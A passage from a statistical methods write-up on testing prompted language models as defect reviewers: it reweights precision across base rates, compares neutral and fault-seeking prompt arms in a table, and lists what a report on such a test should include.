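Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on the base rate, so the experimenter can test on a set that is half defective and adjust the precision afterwards. For a base rate of 5%, each defective item gets a weight of 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1 and each sound item a weight of 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9. The adversarial prompt's 168 hits count as 16.8 and its 23 false alarms as 43.7. Its adjusted precision is therefore 16.8 ÷ 60.5, or 28%.

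| Arm | Precision at 50% | Precision at 20% | Precision at 5% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 91% | 71% | 34% | 9% |
| Neutral, lower threshold | 86% | 61% | 25% | 6% |
| Adversarial | 88% | 65% | 28% | 7% |

Even if the adversarial prompt is better at detection, it has lower precision than the neutral prompt at every base rate because it flags more readily. A team that needs higher precision can raise the adversarial prompt's threshold and should still catch more defects than with the neutral prompt at the same false-positive rate.

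When the base rate is unknown, precision should be reported as a range. For base rates from 2% to 10%, the adversarial prompt's precision is between 13% and 45%. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6.8% to 14.6%, and combining the extremes of both rates widens the precision range to between 9% and 55%.

The same weighting can restore the usual mix of easy and hard defects if the experimenter recorded that mix before selecting defects for the test. It can't correct for kinds of defects or sound work that are missing from the test.

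### What to report

A report on such a test should include:

- The number of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes in each arm, and how often each two arms disagreed.
- Recall and the false-positive rate with 95% intervals, an interval for each difference between arms, and the number of documents as well as defects.
- How the experimenter set the threshold in the third arm, and how closely the false-positive rates matched.
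- Precision at several base rates, such as 1%, 5%, 20% and the test's own.
- Recall for each severity level, with counts, since some levels may contain only a few defects.
- The matching rule, including the judge's prompt and the results of any human checks.
- The exact prompts for every arm, with the model version, temperature, output format, comment limit and number of runs. Mahmud prints the prompts and has released all the models' responses, so others can rescore them.
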